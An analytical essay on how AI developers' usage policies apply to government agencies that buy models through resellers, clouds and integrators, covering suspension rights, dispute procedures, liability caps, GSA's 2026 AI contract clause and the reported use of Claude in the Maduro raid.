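But the power to terminate or suspend applies only "as permitted by applicable law", including the Contract Disputes Act. In a later section, Anthropic promises to keep performing until any claim or appeal is finally resolved, and to comply with any decision of the contracting officer, the government official responsible for the contract. GSA's clause imposes a similar duty. Anthropic could argue that the duty to continue starts only when someone files a claim, which would let it suspend the service first. GSA's clause makes that argument difficult, because it requires a vendor that suspects a breach to keep performing while it pursues a claim.

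Anthropic can also suspend service temporarily if it reasonably believes the service is at risk or under attack. This power would cover an agency account taken over by hackers, but probably not watchlisting, which may harm the people on the list but doesn't endanger Anthropic's systems.

OpenAI's emergency power is much broader. The company can limit or suspend access to prevent or end a "Security Emergency", which it defines as use that could reasonably result in a security risk, a "credible risk of harm", infringement of someone's rights, or liability to OpenAI or a third party. A faulty watchlist that might lead officers to detain the wrong person could fit that definition.

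OpenAI's government addendum limits its power to suspend service. Any suspension for violating OpenAI's policies is subject to the disputes process, and OpenAI must keep performing the contract during a dispute. OpenAI would therefore argue that it suspended service because of a risk of harm, while the agency would argue that the suspension was for violating the policy. In a watchlisting case both could be right, because the forbidden use is what causes the harm.

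The agency could also lose Claude for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. If Carahsoft fails to pay Anthropic, Anthropic's terms let it suspend or terminate the agency's use, again as far as the law permits. Anthropic also has no obligation to take the agency on as a direct customer if its agreement with Carahsoft ends.

Many of these protections apply only to federal agencies. The Contract Disputes Act does not cover a city police department, so Anthropic would have more freedom to cut off its access. A city could still try to rely on Anthropic's promise to keep performing during a dispute, since that promise isn't expressly limited to federal customers.

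### Who pays for a breach

If a federal agency covered by the Anti-Deficiency Act used Claude to put an innocent traveller on a watchlist, and the traveller sued Anthropic for $3 million, Anthropic would have to defend itself. Anthropic's terms would require a private company that misused Claude in this way to defend Anthropic and pay the judgment, but that indemnity does not apply to federal agencies covered by the Act. A state or local agency might still owe the indemnity if its own law allowed it.

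For government customers, OpenAI replaced the clause requiring the customer to indemnify it with promises. The agency warrants that it will not use the service in violation of the agreement, and that its applications and content will not give rise to third-party claims against OpenAI. OpenAI could try to recover its losses by suing for breach of those promises. The government might object that this amounts to an indemnity, and that the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids it too.

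A traveller wrongly placed on a watchlist would have trouble suing under either OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms. OpenAI's terms expressly deny third parties that right. Anthropic's do not, but the traveller would still have to show that the contract was meant to benefit people in that position. The traveller would ordinarily have to rely on privacy or constitutional law instead.

Both developers also limit what they can recover from the agency. Anthropic's terms exclude indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue and goodwill. For most other losses, the terms cap each party's liability at the fees the reseller paid Anthropic for the agency's use in the previous 12 months. The cap has exceptions for fraud and a few other matters, but none for breaking the usage policy.

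OpenAI kept more of its rights. Its terms let it claim indirect losses when a customer breaks the usage policies. They also cap damages at 12 months' payments, but the cap does not apply to gross negligence or "willful misconduct". If officials knowingly went ahead with a use that OpenAI forbade, OpenAI could argue that the cap did not apply. The agency would probably respond that its lawyers had approved the programme in good faith.

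Read literally, OpenAI's cap would be zero for a customer that buys through a reseller. The cap is the amount that the "customer paid to OpenAI", but an agency that buys through Carahsoft pays Carahsoft. OpenAI would surely argue that money paid through its reseller counts. Anthropic's wording avoids the problem by referring to the reseller's payments.

### A breach in month three

In a hypothetical case, a border agency orders Claude through Carahsoft for one year from 1 January, under the terms described above. It pays $1 for the whole agency, as in the offer that has now ended. In March, analysts upload travel records, have Claude score travellers for trustworthiness, and nominate the lowest scorers for a watchlist. This breaks the June 2024 policy, and Anthropic finds out.

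In late March Anthropic gives the agency written notice, identifying the rule and asking how staff are using Claude. The agency must cooperate if the request is reasonable. It replies that the screening is lawful and that it considers the scores a measure of security risk, not trustworthiness.

The next step under the Contract Disputes Act is a written claim to the contracting officer. On a schedule order, the ordering agency's contracting officer can decide disputes about performance, but disputes about the terms of the schedule contract go to GSA's contracting officer. This dispute depends on what the usage policy means, so it may well belong with GSA.

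Anthropic may not be able to file the claim itself. The Act gives that right to the contractor, and Carahsoft signed the order and receives the payment. Anthropic could argue that its own terms make it a party, but Avue's defeat makes that risky. It would be safer for Carahsoft to sponsor Anthropic's claim. Under long-standing case law, a prime contractor can do this only if it may be liable to its supplier for the loss. Carahsoft would also have to be willing to bring a claim against its own customer.

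Suppose Carahsoft files a claim on 15 April for $80,000 in direct losses. Claims of $100,000 or less don't need the formal certification that larger ones do, and the contracting officer must decide them within 60 days if the contractor asks. The officer denies the claim in mid-June. If the officer had missed the deadline, Carahsoft could have treated the claim as denied.

Carahsoft now has 90 days to appeal to the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. It could ask the board for an accelerated procedure, which aims to resolve claims of this size within 180 days. If Carahsoft appealed within a week and the board met its target, the board would rule in mid-December, about two weeks before the order ended. The loser could then generally appeal to the federal court of appeals that heard Avue's case.

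Anthropic has to keep providing Claude throughout the dispute, so the analysts could continue scoring travellers for almost all of the order's term. The board can award money and interpret the contract, but it ordinarily can't require the agency to stop.

Even if Carahsoft won, the fee cap would leave it almost nothing to recover. The exact amount depends on the price, and sources describe the $1 offer differently. Carahsoft described it as a price per organisation, Wilkinson reported it as $1 per user, and Anthropic called it a "$1/month offer" on its help page for public-sector customers. That page also lists a standard price of $60 per seat per month. The table assumes 1,000 users, three months of service before the breach, and a reseller that passed the full price to Anthropic.

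| Assumed price | Fees counted towards the cap | Recoverable from an $80,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 per organisation, paid once | $1 | $1 |
| $1 per organisation per month | $3 | $3 |
| $1 per user, paid once | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $60 per user per month | $180,000 | $80,000 |

At the assumed price of $1 for the whole agency, Anthropic would recover at most one dollar, or less if Carahsoft kept part of it. The terms don't specify when the 12-month period ends, so in the monthly examples Anthropic could argue that later payments count. Under current usage-based pricing, the cap would depend on how much the agency had used Claude. Even a small pilot could cause serious harm, because a few thousand cheap requests might be enough to screen a few thousand people.

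Carahsoft would therefore probably do better to ask for an interpretation of the contract, which the Contract Disputes Act also allows a contractor to do, than to claim money. It could ask for a ruling that the usage policy forbids scoring travellers, and the fee cap would be irrelevant because Carahsoft would not be seeking damages. If the ruling became final while the order was still running, Anthropic's promise to keep performing during the dispute would no longer protect the agency, and Anthropic could try to terminate for breach.

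Most disputes would probably outlast the order, however. When the order expired, it would be simpler for Anthropic to decline to supply the agency again, if its agreement with Carahsoft let it refuse. Anthropic could also insist on selling to the agency directly, which it offers to do at the same discount under the October 2026 agreement. A direct sale would make Anthropic the contractor and let it bring its own claim, but would not by itself remove the duty to continue service during a dispute.

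## GSA's AI clause and which document wins

Another document in the same contract can override a usage policy, even one the agency has accepted. GSA's standard clause on licence terms already ranks above the policy, but it mostly limits the developer's remedies and leaves the policy's restrictions on use in place. In 2026 GSA wrote clause 552.239-7001 for AI purchases, which could override those restrictions. It published a draft in March, replaced it with a milder one in June, and issued the clause in late September.

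### The March draft

GSA released the first draft of its AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, shortly after the government's public break with Anthropic. The draft would have required the contractor to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". If an agency could lawfully profile travellers, it could have used the model to do so, even if the developer's usage policy forbade profiling. A developer that discovered the profiling could not have withdrawn the licence during the contract.

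Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies". A model may refuse a request because of its training, or because the developer runs a separate filter that blocks certain requests. GSA added that this rule did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

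A developer would therefore have had to switch off a filter that blocked requests to rank suspects, but would not have had to retrain a model that had learned to decline them. It is unclear what would have happened if the trained model kept declining. The draft forbade supplying a system that refused, but it didn't require the supplier to retrain the model, which was the change most likely to fix the problem. The draft also didn't define "discretionary policies". Anthropic's ban on suggesting whom to investigate would almost certainly have counted as one, since no law requires it.

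GSA drafted the clause as part of the schedule of supplies and services, the description of the purchase, which ranks first in the order of precedence. Software licences rank fourth, as GSA confirmed in a 2018 rule. The draft also provided that the clause would override any conflicting policies or commercial agreements of the contractor or the developer. The law firm Wilson Sonsini concluded that any limits on lawful government use in a supplier's standard terms "would likely be ineffective".

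### A reseller answering for a developer

The March draft made the prime contractor responsible for a "Service Provider", a company that provides, operates or licenses the AI system but is not a party to the contract. Anthropic fits that description when it sells Claude through Carahsoft. If Claude had refused to profile travellers because of Anthropic's policy, Carahsoft would have been in breach, even though it does not control how Claude behaves. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) pointed out that the contractor was responsible even for providers that were not its subcontractors.

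Smaller sellers had the same problem with less bargaining power. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have been responsible for its AI supplier's compliance with the whole clause, even though its only agreement with that supplier was non-negotiable click-through terms.

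The draft also required resellers to grant rights they might not have. If Anthropic's agreement with Carahsoft forbade profiling, Carahsoft could still have signed the clause, but it could not have given the government a right it had never received. The government would probably have had a claim against Carahsoft but not Anthropic. Carahsoft would then have had to obtain wider rights from Anthropic or stop selling Claude, so the clause would have affected developers mainly through commercial pressure on their resellers.

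The last paragraph of the draft let the agency and the contractor revise certain parts of the clause in an individual order, including the paragraph containing the licence and the refusal ban. A contractor could have restored a ban on profiling this way, but only with the agency's consent.

GSA had planned to add the clause to all existing and new schedule contracts through its next "mass modification", which amends every schedule contract at once, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). It gave the public two weeks to comment. On 19 March, a day before the deadline, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April at industry's request and removed the clause from that modification, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*.

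### The June draft

GSA published its second draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) described it as "pulling back" from the lawful-purpose licence. The new licence covered use only within the scope of the contract or order, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The ban on refusals was in the old licence paragraph and seems to have been removed with it.

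The June draft still outranked conflicting commercial terms, but this affected usage policies much less because the narrower licence conflicted with fewer of their restrictions. March's lawful-purpose licence conflicted with almost every restriction a developer might impose on lawful government work. Under the June licence, a restriction conflicted only if it prevented something the agency had actually ordered.

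GSA also changed how the clause reached developers by relying more on flow-down, which requires the prime contractor to put certain terms into its own agreements with suppliers. The June version had four companion clauses for this purpose, according to Crowell & Moring. Its requirements covered developers, operators, integrators and service providers throughout the supply chain, including companies with no part in the prime contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*).

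If Anthropic signed such terms with Carahsoft, Carahsoft could enforce them against Anthropic, which is better for a reseller than answering for a company that has promised it nothing. But flow-down only passes the government's terms to the developer, and does not pass the developer's usage policy to the agency. It also doesn't give the developer a contract with the government, so it would not have helped Avue.

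### What industry and a procurement scholar wanted changed

GSA held a listening session on 14 July and received more than 75 written comments by the 3 August deadline. The licence seems to have stopped being the main complaint by then. The Professional Services Council (PSC), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but still wanted GSA to clarify the clause's scope, narrow the government's ownership of data and intellectual property, and phase in the requirements (PSC, 2026).

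Several groups argued that the draft put duties on the wrong companies. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell through GSA contracts, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors cannot control a model they don't own. BSA, a software industry group, wanted the clause to apply only to developers. It argued that other service providers probably couldn't comply unless they built and ran custom systems for the government.

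Models that anyone can download were a separate difficulty, because a contractor might run one on its own servers without ever dealing with the developer, and so have nobody to pass the government's terms to. PSC called the flow-down duties for these developers unworkable. In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), ACT asked GSA to exclude them if they did not host the model themselves. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the potential exclusion of open-source AI and to the draft's "unbiased AI principles", according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

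GSA accepted much of this. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes an Nvidia executive's comment that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final clause flows down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the prime contractor must use "best efforts" to vet them. GSA also removed most of the language on unbiased AI and capped the contractor's liability for the cost of removing a system after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order.

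Jessica Tillipman, who directs the procurement law programme at George Washington University, influenced another change. She had proposed a test for when records of the government's AI use reveal too much about its work, and GSA adopted a similar definition. It covers information that exposes how an agency operates or allows someone to infer its nonpublic activities. The definition affects what a developer may learn about a forbidden use, but doesn't change which uses are forbidden.

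Industry got much less on partly open models. A prime contractor need not pass down the clause's foreign-control requirements for a model whose architecture, weights, code and data are all public, but this exception doesn't cover a model with only public weights. Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah'* that some commenters who were relieved by the final clause still worried about how it would work in practice.

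### The clause GSA issued

GSA announced the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington. GSA issued it as a class deviation, an approved departure from an agency's procurement regulations that officials can use before formal rulemaking.

The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists chatbots, agents and AI-enabled document tools among the products the clause covers. The clause does not apply to a contract if the contractor uses the model only in its own internal systems.

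When the clause applies, it takes precedence over conflicting contractor policies, terms of service and other commercial agreements, including terms that a user accepts by clicking a button or merely using a website. A developer's usage policy is clearly covered, but the clause overrides it only where the two conflict. Most of the clause's known requirements concern data protection, accuracy, notice and foreign control, and none of those requirements gives an agency a right to profile people.

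The flow-down duty covers subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model processing government data. The clause defines a subcontractor as any supplier or vendor that provides something in connection with the contract and "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data". If an agency buys Claude through Carahsoft but Anthropic runs the service, Anthropic is a subcontractor, even if its agreement with Carahsoft uses a different term.

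If Amazon runs Claude on its own cloud, Amazon handles the data. Anthropic's schedule terms state that Anthropic has no technical access to what an agency submits there, so the flow-down duty may stop at Amazon. Meta would be even further removed if a contractor downloaded Llama and ran it on a government network. In both cases the government's terms may never reach the developer, but this doesn't free the agency from a usage policy it has accepted in its own contract.

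The final clause's terms on licensing and refusals are less certain. Will describes the changes GSA made after the June draft and mentions neither subject. GSA probably kept the June approach, since contractors would have noticed if a licence they had already successfully opposed had returned. But that is an inference from silence, so a reseller should read the licence paragraph closely before signing.

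One sentence in the final clause requires the contractor to use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model "to respond to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". An agency could argue that a model that declines to analyse travellers' records does not meet this requirement. The argument seems weak, because the rest of the sentence is about accuracy and objectivity, and a developer could say it is reasonable to leave a safety restriction in place. But it is slightly stronger than it would have been under the March version, where the corresponding passage required only that the system be truthful when responding.

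| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | Scope of the contract or order | Probably as in June |
| Refusals based on the supplier's policies | Forbidden, but no duty to retrain | Ban apparently dropped | Probably no ban, but a duty of reasonable efforts to respond |
| Conflict with commercial terms | Clause wins | Clause wins | Clause wins |
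| Developer's compliance | Prime contractor answers for it | Flow-down by role in the supply chain | Flow-down to suppliers that handle government data |

The government can also suspend its use of a model "at any time" under the final version of the clause. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed a performance problem. A developer, by contrast, must generally keep serving the agency during a dispute.

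### Which contracts the clause reaches

*GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) lets contracting officers decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts. If they do, the contractor must receive "appropriate consideration", meaning something of value in return. Solicitations that GSA issued on or after 19 October must include the clause where it applies, and officers could choose to use it earlier.

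GSA can change schedule contracts faster through a mass modification, and it planned to include the clause in one called Refresh 34, scheduled for 6 November. Carahsoft signed its contract long before GSA had any AI terms, but the contract runs until 2028, so accepting the modification would add the clause to it. While the March draft was still open, the law firm Bradley (2026) advised companies to have lawyers examine the clause before accepting such a modification. An order that an agency had already placed would ordinarily keep its original terms unless the agency and the reseller changed it too.

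The deviation covers GSA's own procurements, including the schedule contracts that other agencies order from. It does not cover agreements the Pentagon negotiates directly with developers. Bradley expects the council that writes government-wide purchasing rules to follow with its own rule.

GSA still has to go through formal rulemaking, with Federal Register publication and a full public comment period. The two earlier rounds of comment did not complete that process. In June, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) asked only for feedback before "future action", which could be a deviation, a formal rule or both. GSA had announced no dates for the rulemaking when it issued the clause. The deviation stays in effect until GSA rescinds it or makes it a permanent regulation.

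A later rule could change the licence again. Readers will have to look for such changes themselves, because GSA does not expect to publish line-by-line comparisons of its revised regulations. Koses suggests using AI tools to compare the texts.

### An order for "data analysis"

Suppose a border agency orders Claude through Carahsoft and describes the purchase only as "data analysis". The terms attached to the contract forbid profiling people. The agency's analysts want to combine travel histories with social media posts to build a risk profile of each traveller, and use the profiles to choose whom to nominate for a watchlist. Assume the law allows this.

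Without GSA's AI clause, the ban would probably bind the agency. The order ranks above the attached terms, but the two don't conflict, because the agency can analyse cargo records, visa backlogs or staffing without profiling anyone. Tribunals generally try to give every part of a contract some effect, and here they can do so by treating the ban as a limit on how the agency analyses data.

Under the March draft, the ban would not apply. The licence would cover any lawful government purpose, and profiling is lawful in this example. The ban would restrict that licence, so the two would conflict, and the clause would take precedence. The words "data analysis" would hardly matter, because the agency's rights would come from the licence. If Claude refused to build the profiles because of a filter that enforced Anthropic's policy, Carahsoft would be in breach.

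Under the June draft, the agency's rights depend on the scope of its order. The agency would argue that profiling is a kind of data analysis, so the licence covers it and overrides the ban. Carahsoft could answer that the licence extends only as far as the contract, and the contract includes the ban. Carahsoft has the better argument, and the ban probably still binds, because a general phrase like "data analysis" doesn't show that both sides agreed to profiling in particular.

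The result could change if the agency added a few words to the order.

| Wording of the order | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| "Data analysis" | Ban lapses | Ban probably binds |
| "Data analysis, including risk profiles of travellers" | Ban lapses | Ban probably lapses |
| "Data analysis, subject to the developer's usage policy" | Ban binds only if these words count as revising the licence | Ban binds |

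If the final clause kept the June licence, it gives the June results.

An order that names risk profiles makes it much harder to read the documents as consistent, because Carahsoft has agreed to supply a model for profiling and a ban on profiling would defeat part of the purchase. If Claude refused to profile people under that order, Carahsoft might be failing to deliver what it sold, whereas under the general order Claude would be declining something the contract forbids.

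Many orders would be harder to classify. "Passenger risk assessment" could mean checking whether a passport is on a list of stolen documents, which needs no profile, or scoring each passenger by age, travel companions and past trips. An agency that wanted to score passengers could argue that the phrase covers it, and a reseller that objected could reply that checking passports is a reasonable reading.

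Agency officials and the reseller write and sign these descriptions, and the developer may never see them. The officials want wording broad enough to cover future work, and the reseller wants the sale. The two parties could also sign an order for "data analysis" and add profiling in a modification six months later, without the developer's signature.

A developer can protect itself only through its own agreement with the reseller. It could require Carahsoft to repeat the usage policy in every order and to reject any order that describes a forbidden use. But if Carahsoft broke the agreement, the developer would have a claim only against Carahsoft.

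## Models sold inside other companies' products

An agency that orders Claude or ChatGPT from a reseller at least knows which model it is buying. Many agencies get a model as part of a larger product, such as a cloud account or an intelligence platform, and sign a contract that is mostly about that product. An agency can also run a model that it or a contractor downloaded for free, without an account with the developer.

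### Claude on Amazon's cloud

Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives customers access to models from many developers. Agencies can use it in GovCloud, a separate part of AWS for sensitive government data. AWS sends the bill, but Anthropic is the legal seller of Claude, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, which collects each developer's terms. Anthropic's terms there date from August 2025, and a customer accepts them by using Claude.

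These terms favour Anthropic more than the ones in Carahsoft's schedule contract do. The customer and its users must follow the usage policy, and Anthropic can suspend them if it reasonably believes they are breaking the policy. Anthropic doesn't promise to keep serving the customer during a dispute. Disputes go to arbitration. If a customer's misuse gets Anthropic sued, the customer must pay any judgment.

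If the customer were a federal agency, federal law would override some of this, including the indemnity. It wouldn't override the usage policy, but it is unclear whether the agency ever accepts that policy. The terms let someone accept them for an organisation only if that person has the authority to bind it, and in a federal agency that authority normally belongs to contracting officers. An analyst who starts using Claude from the agency's GovCloud account almost certainly lacks that authority, and may not have read the terms either. AWS has dropped setup steps that customers once had to complete before using a model, and now leaves them to look up the licence themselves.

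Anthropic would do better to rely on the agency's cloud contract. Under AWS's general service terms, anyone who uses another developer's model on Bedrock agrees to that developer's terms. If a contracting officer signed an order that incorporates the service terms, the agency would find it harder to deny that it accepted the usage policy. But the officer would have had to follow the service terms to Anthropic's terms, and then to the policy, to learn that the policy forbids profiling.

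AWS runs Claude on Bedrock, and its terms let it share usage information with Anthropic but not the content of customers' requests. AWS also offers Claude Platform on AWS, for which Anthropic processes the requests itself, outside Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's usage policy applies to both. Two offices in the same agency could use different products without realising that only one office was sending its requests to Anthropic.

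Google's cloud works much like Bedrock. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Google hosts and manages Claude on Vertex AI, and Anthropic takes no responsibility for the platform. Google's own Gemini models are a simpler case because Google is both the developer and the cloud provider.

### OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud

According to Microsoft, Anthropic operates Claude when customers buy it on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. But Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models on Azure (InfoQ, 2026), and Microsoft's rules seem to replace OpenAI's.

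Microsoft's model-specific terms for Azure apply xAI's usage policy to anyone who uses Grok and a set of Meta's restrictions to anyone who uses Llama, but they have no entry for OpenAI. *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), from the software company Optro, tells customers which policies are behind its AI features. It lists Microsoft's code of conduct for OpenAI models on Azure, and OpenAI's usage policy only for models that Optro gets from OpenAI directly. Both documents suggest that OpenAI's usage policy does not carry over to customers who use its models through Azure.

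A police department that used GPT on Azure would therefore probably not need the approval that OpenAI requires for law enforcement uses. OpenAI may have a private agreement with Microsoft that covers such customers, but any complaint under it would be against Microsoft, not the police.

Microsoft began selling GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023, seven months before OpenAI dropped its ban on military use, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024). That October, a Microsoft specialist presented slides at Los Angeles Air Force Base on how the Pentagon and federal enforcement agencies could use OpenAI's models through Azure. Poulson, in *'Your AI is Your Rifle'*, describes this as pitching violations of OpenAI's ban. That description is right only if the ban applied to Microsoft's customers, which is doubtful if they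 had agreed only to Microsoft's terms. Either way, OpenAI's policy in 2023 was not a reliable guide to whether the Pentagon could buy GPT-4.

In September 2024 US Africa Command, which runs American military operations on most of the continent, justified buying Microsoft's Azure without considering other suppliers. It listed "OpenAI tools" among the features that made Azure essential to its mission. The purchase, worth less than $15 million, went through the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud programme. When The Intercept asked OpenAI about it, a spokesperson denied that the company had any partnership with the command and suggested asking Microsoft. This was probably an accurate description of the contracts, but OpenAI, which the purchase document named, said nothing about what the command would do with its models.

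The terms for Grok and Llama on Azure give the developer a stronger position. They make xAI and Meta intended third-party beneficiaries "with the right to enforce" the restrictions, so either company could act against a customer that signed only with Microsoft. Avue had no such clause. It is unclear how much the clause would help against a federal agency, because the Contract Disputes Act gives claims to the contractor, which here is Microsoft or one of its resellers.

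### Amazon's and Microsoft's own rules

Both cloud companies have their own rules, which also cover other developers' models. These rules matter most when the developer's policy does not apply to the agency.

Amazon's usage rules for AI are short. The Responsible AI Policy that AWS published in January 2025 forbids "unlawful tracking, monitoring, and identification", so an agency with legal authority to track someone complies with that rule. Customers who use AI for consequential decisions must assess the risks and put suitable human oversight in place. Customers must also tell AWS what they intend to use its AI services for if it asks.

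The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct is much closer to Anthropic's policy. It too forbids unlawful tracking, but a separate rule forbids ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking of a person without their valid consent, even where the law allows it. Another rule forbids "social scoring or predictive profiling" that would lead to unfavourable treatment. Using a model to score travellers for a watchlist would probably break this rule, because officers use watchlists to treat the people on them less favourably, for example by searching them or keeping them off a flight.

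Microsoft allows police and other public bodies to infer sensitive information about people without their consent if they do so lawfully and under judicial oversight. Its rule on persistent tracking has no such exception.

| Task | Amazon | Microsoft | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a person over time | Forbidden if unlawful | Forbidden without consent | Forbidden without consent | No monitoring of private information without authorisation |
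| Scoring travellers by their behaviour | No specific rule | Forbidden if it leads to unfavourable treatment | Forbidden without notification or consent | Forbidden |
| Suggesting whom to investigate | Probably allowed with human oversight | Probably allowed with human oversight, unless based only on profiling | Forbidden | Only with OpenAI's approval |

Suppose a border agency uses Claude on Bedrock to score travellers, and the law allows it. If Anthropic's policy doesn't bind the agency, Amazon's rules probably won't stop the scoring. If the agency used GPT on Azure instead, OpenAI's policy probably wouldn't apply, but Microsoft's code would still forbid much of the work.

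Microsoft is also better placed to act than a developer further down the chain, since it runs the model and often has the contract. Customers who break the code may lose access "at Microsoft's sole discretion". Under a federal contract, the duty to keep performing during a dispute would probably limit that discretion. Microsoft also sells the government much more than AI, and might hesitate to jeopardize that business over a few thousand risk scores.

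### What an integrator has to pass on

When an integrator builds Claude into its own product, the integrator is Anthropic's customer and the agency's staff are the integrator's users. Anthropic's Bedrock terms allow this and require the users to follow the usage policy as well. The integrator is responsible for everything that happens under its account, and has to pay if a user's breach gets Anthropic sued.

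But those terms don't explicitly require the integrator to get the agency to agree to the policy. An older version, from when Anthropic still called the document an acceptable use policy, required the customer to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that its users complied. An integrator could meet either standard by putting the policy in its contract with the agency, training the agency's staff, or building a product that can't do the forbidden things. It could also do nothing and accept the risk.

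Black Forest Labs, whose image models Microsoft sells on Azure, has more specific terms. Anyone who builds a product on the models must bind end users to an enforceable agreement that protects Black Forest Labs at least as well as its own usage policy does. They must also immediately cut off any user whom Black Forest Labs reasonably suspects of breaking that agreement. These terms flow down from the developer to the end user, the opposite direction from GSA's AI clause, which sends the government's terms towards the developer. Anthropic or OpenAI could ask integrators for terms like Black Forest Labs', and may already do so in private agreements.

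Some software companies pass on developers' usage policies by linking to them. Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) makes any model that Hyland supplies through Bedrock subject to AWS's service terms and the developer's terms, and links to both. An agency that bought document-management software from Hyland might have agreed to both sets of terms. But a contracting officer who read only Hyland's page would find no forbidden uses listed there.

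Suspending an integrator's account can affect customers who haven't broken the usage policy. If a border agency builds a watchlist with an integrator's case-management tool, Anthropic can suspend the integrator's account, but a hospital and a city council that use the same tool might lose it too. The integrator would then be failing to deliver what it had sold them. Anthropic would probably first ask the integrator to deal with the border agency, and the integrator would have to decide whether to confront its own customer.

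More than one company can come between an AI developer and a government user. In August 2024, Microsoft and Palantir partnered to offer AI services centred on GPT-4 to defence and intelligence agencies in classified environments, according to Fortune (2024). An analyst at one of those agencies could be using Palantir's software on Microsoft's cloud to query OpenAI's model.

### Claude and the capture of Maduro

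In January 2026, this kind of arrangement led to a public dispute. The Pentagon had been using Claude in classified work through a partnership with Palantir. Claude was the only model from the Pentagon's original group of AI suppliers in classified use at that point, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. The Palantir products that ran Claude reportedly included Maven, which the military uses to combine intelligence and identify targets.

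On 3 January US special operations forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Venezuela's defence ministry said 83 people died, according to a Guardian report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In February the Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) also cites two sources who said the military had used Claude in the raid. Claude's role is unclear. Summarising documents and choosing targets would both count as using it, but Anthropic's policy treats them very differently.

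Accounts of Anthropic's question differ. TRT World, retelling the Journal's report, says an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used Claude. Scientific American says an Anthropic executive approached Palantir. A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid at all. If the official is right, Anthropic didn't know its model had been used in one of the year's most prominent military operations.

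The official also said that the question "caused real concerns" at the Pentagon because it suggested that Anthropic might disapprove. The official said the Pentagon would reconsider the partnership. Anthropic declined to say whether the military had used Claude. Its spokesperson said only that any use of Claude, including by governments, had to comply with its usage policies, and that it worked closely with partners to ensure this. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by thezvi, which draws partly on private sources, says that Anthropic had no problem with the raid and never objected to any of the Pentagon's uses of Claude.

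These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A company can ask how its product was used without objecting to the use, but an official who heard about the question from a contractor during a tense contract negotiation could easily take it as an objection. Most of the accounts come from unnamed people with an interest in the outcome, so it is hard to be confident about anything except that someone at Anthropic asked Palantir a question.

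It is also uncertain which rules applied. Reuters reported that Anthropic's usage policies still bound the government when it got Claude through third parties. That would be true only if Palantir's contract with the Pentagon included the policies, or if the Pentagon had accepted them some other way. Anthropic had its own agreement with the Pentagon from July 2025. According to thezvi, that agreement explicitly limited domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the contracts are confidential, and those limits may not have covered work under Palantir's contract. Anthropic could also have relaxed its ordinary rules through its exception for government customers.

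Even if every contract had contained the full usage policy, Anthropic would have needed someone else to tell it what had happened. Its standard terms require customers to answer reasonable questions about compliance, so if its agreement with Palantir had a similar clause, Anthropic was entitled to ask. But Palantir had good reasons to say little, since the operation was classified and the Pentagon is one of its main customers. Asking was also risky for Anthropic, because the Pentagon treated the question itself as a reason to doubt the company.

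The Pentagon could also pressure Anthropic through its own contractors. It later labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Scientific American pointed out that such a label could effectively force contractors to remove Claude from sensitive work. If a developer threatens to withdraw its model from an integrator to influence an agency, the agency can tell the integrator to remove the model first.

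### Models with no account to close

Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron are open-weight models, meaning the developer publishes the weights. An agency can run them on its own servers without sending anything to the developer.

Open-weight models still come with licences, which can forbid particular uses. Llama's licence incorporates Meta's usage policy, which bans military use and collecting sensitive information without a legal right to do so. Anyone who downloads the model accepts the licence. If they break it, Meta can terminate the licence, and they must then delete the model.

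Anthropic can enforce a suspension by refusing to answer requests from an account, but Meta can't cut off a copy of Llama that runs on a customer's own servers. If a border agency used Llama to compile illegal dossiers on travellers and Meta terminated its licence, the agency's copy would keep working until the agency deleted it, either voluntarily or on the orders of someone with authority over it. Meta would probably not find out about the dossiers in the first place, particularly if the agency ran the model on a closed network.

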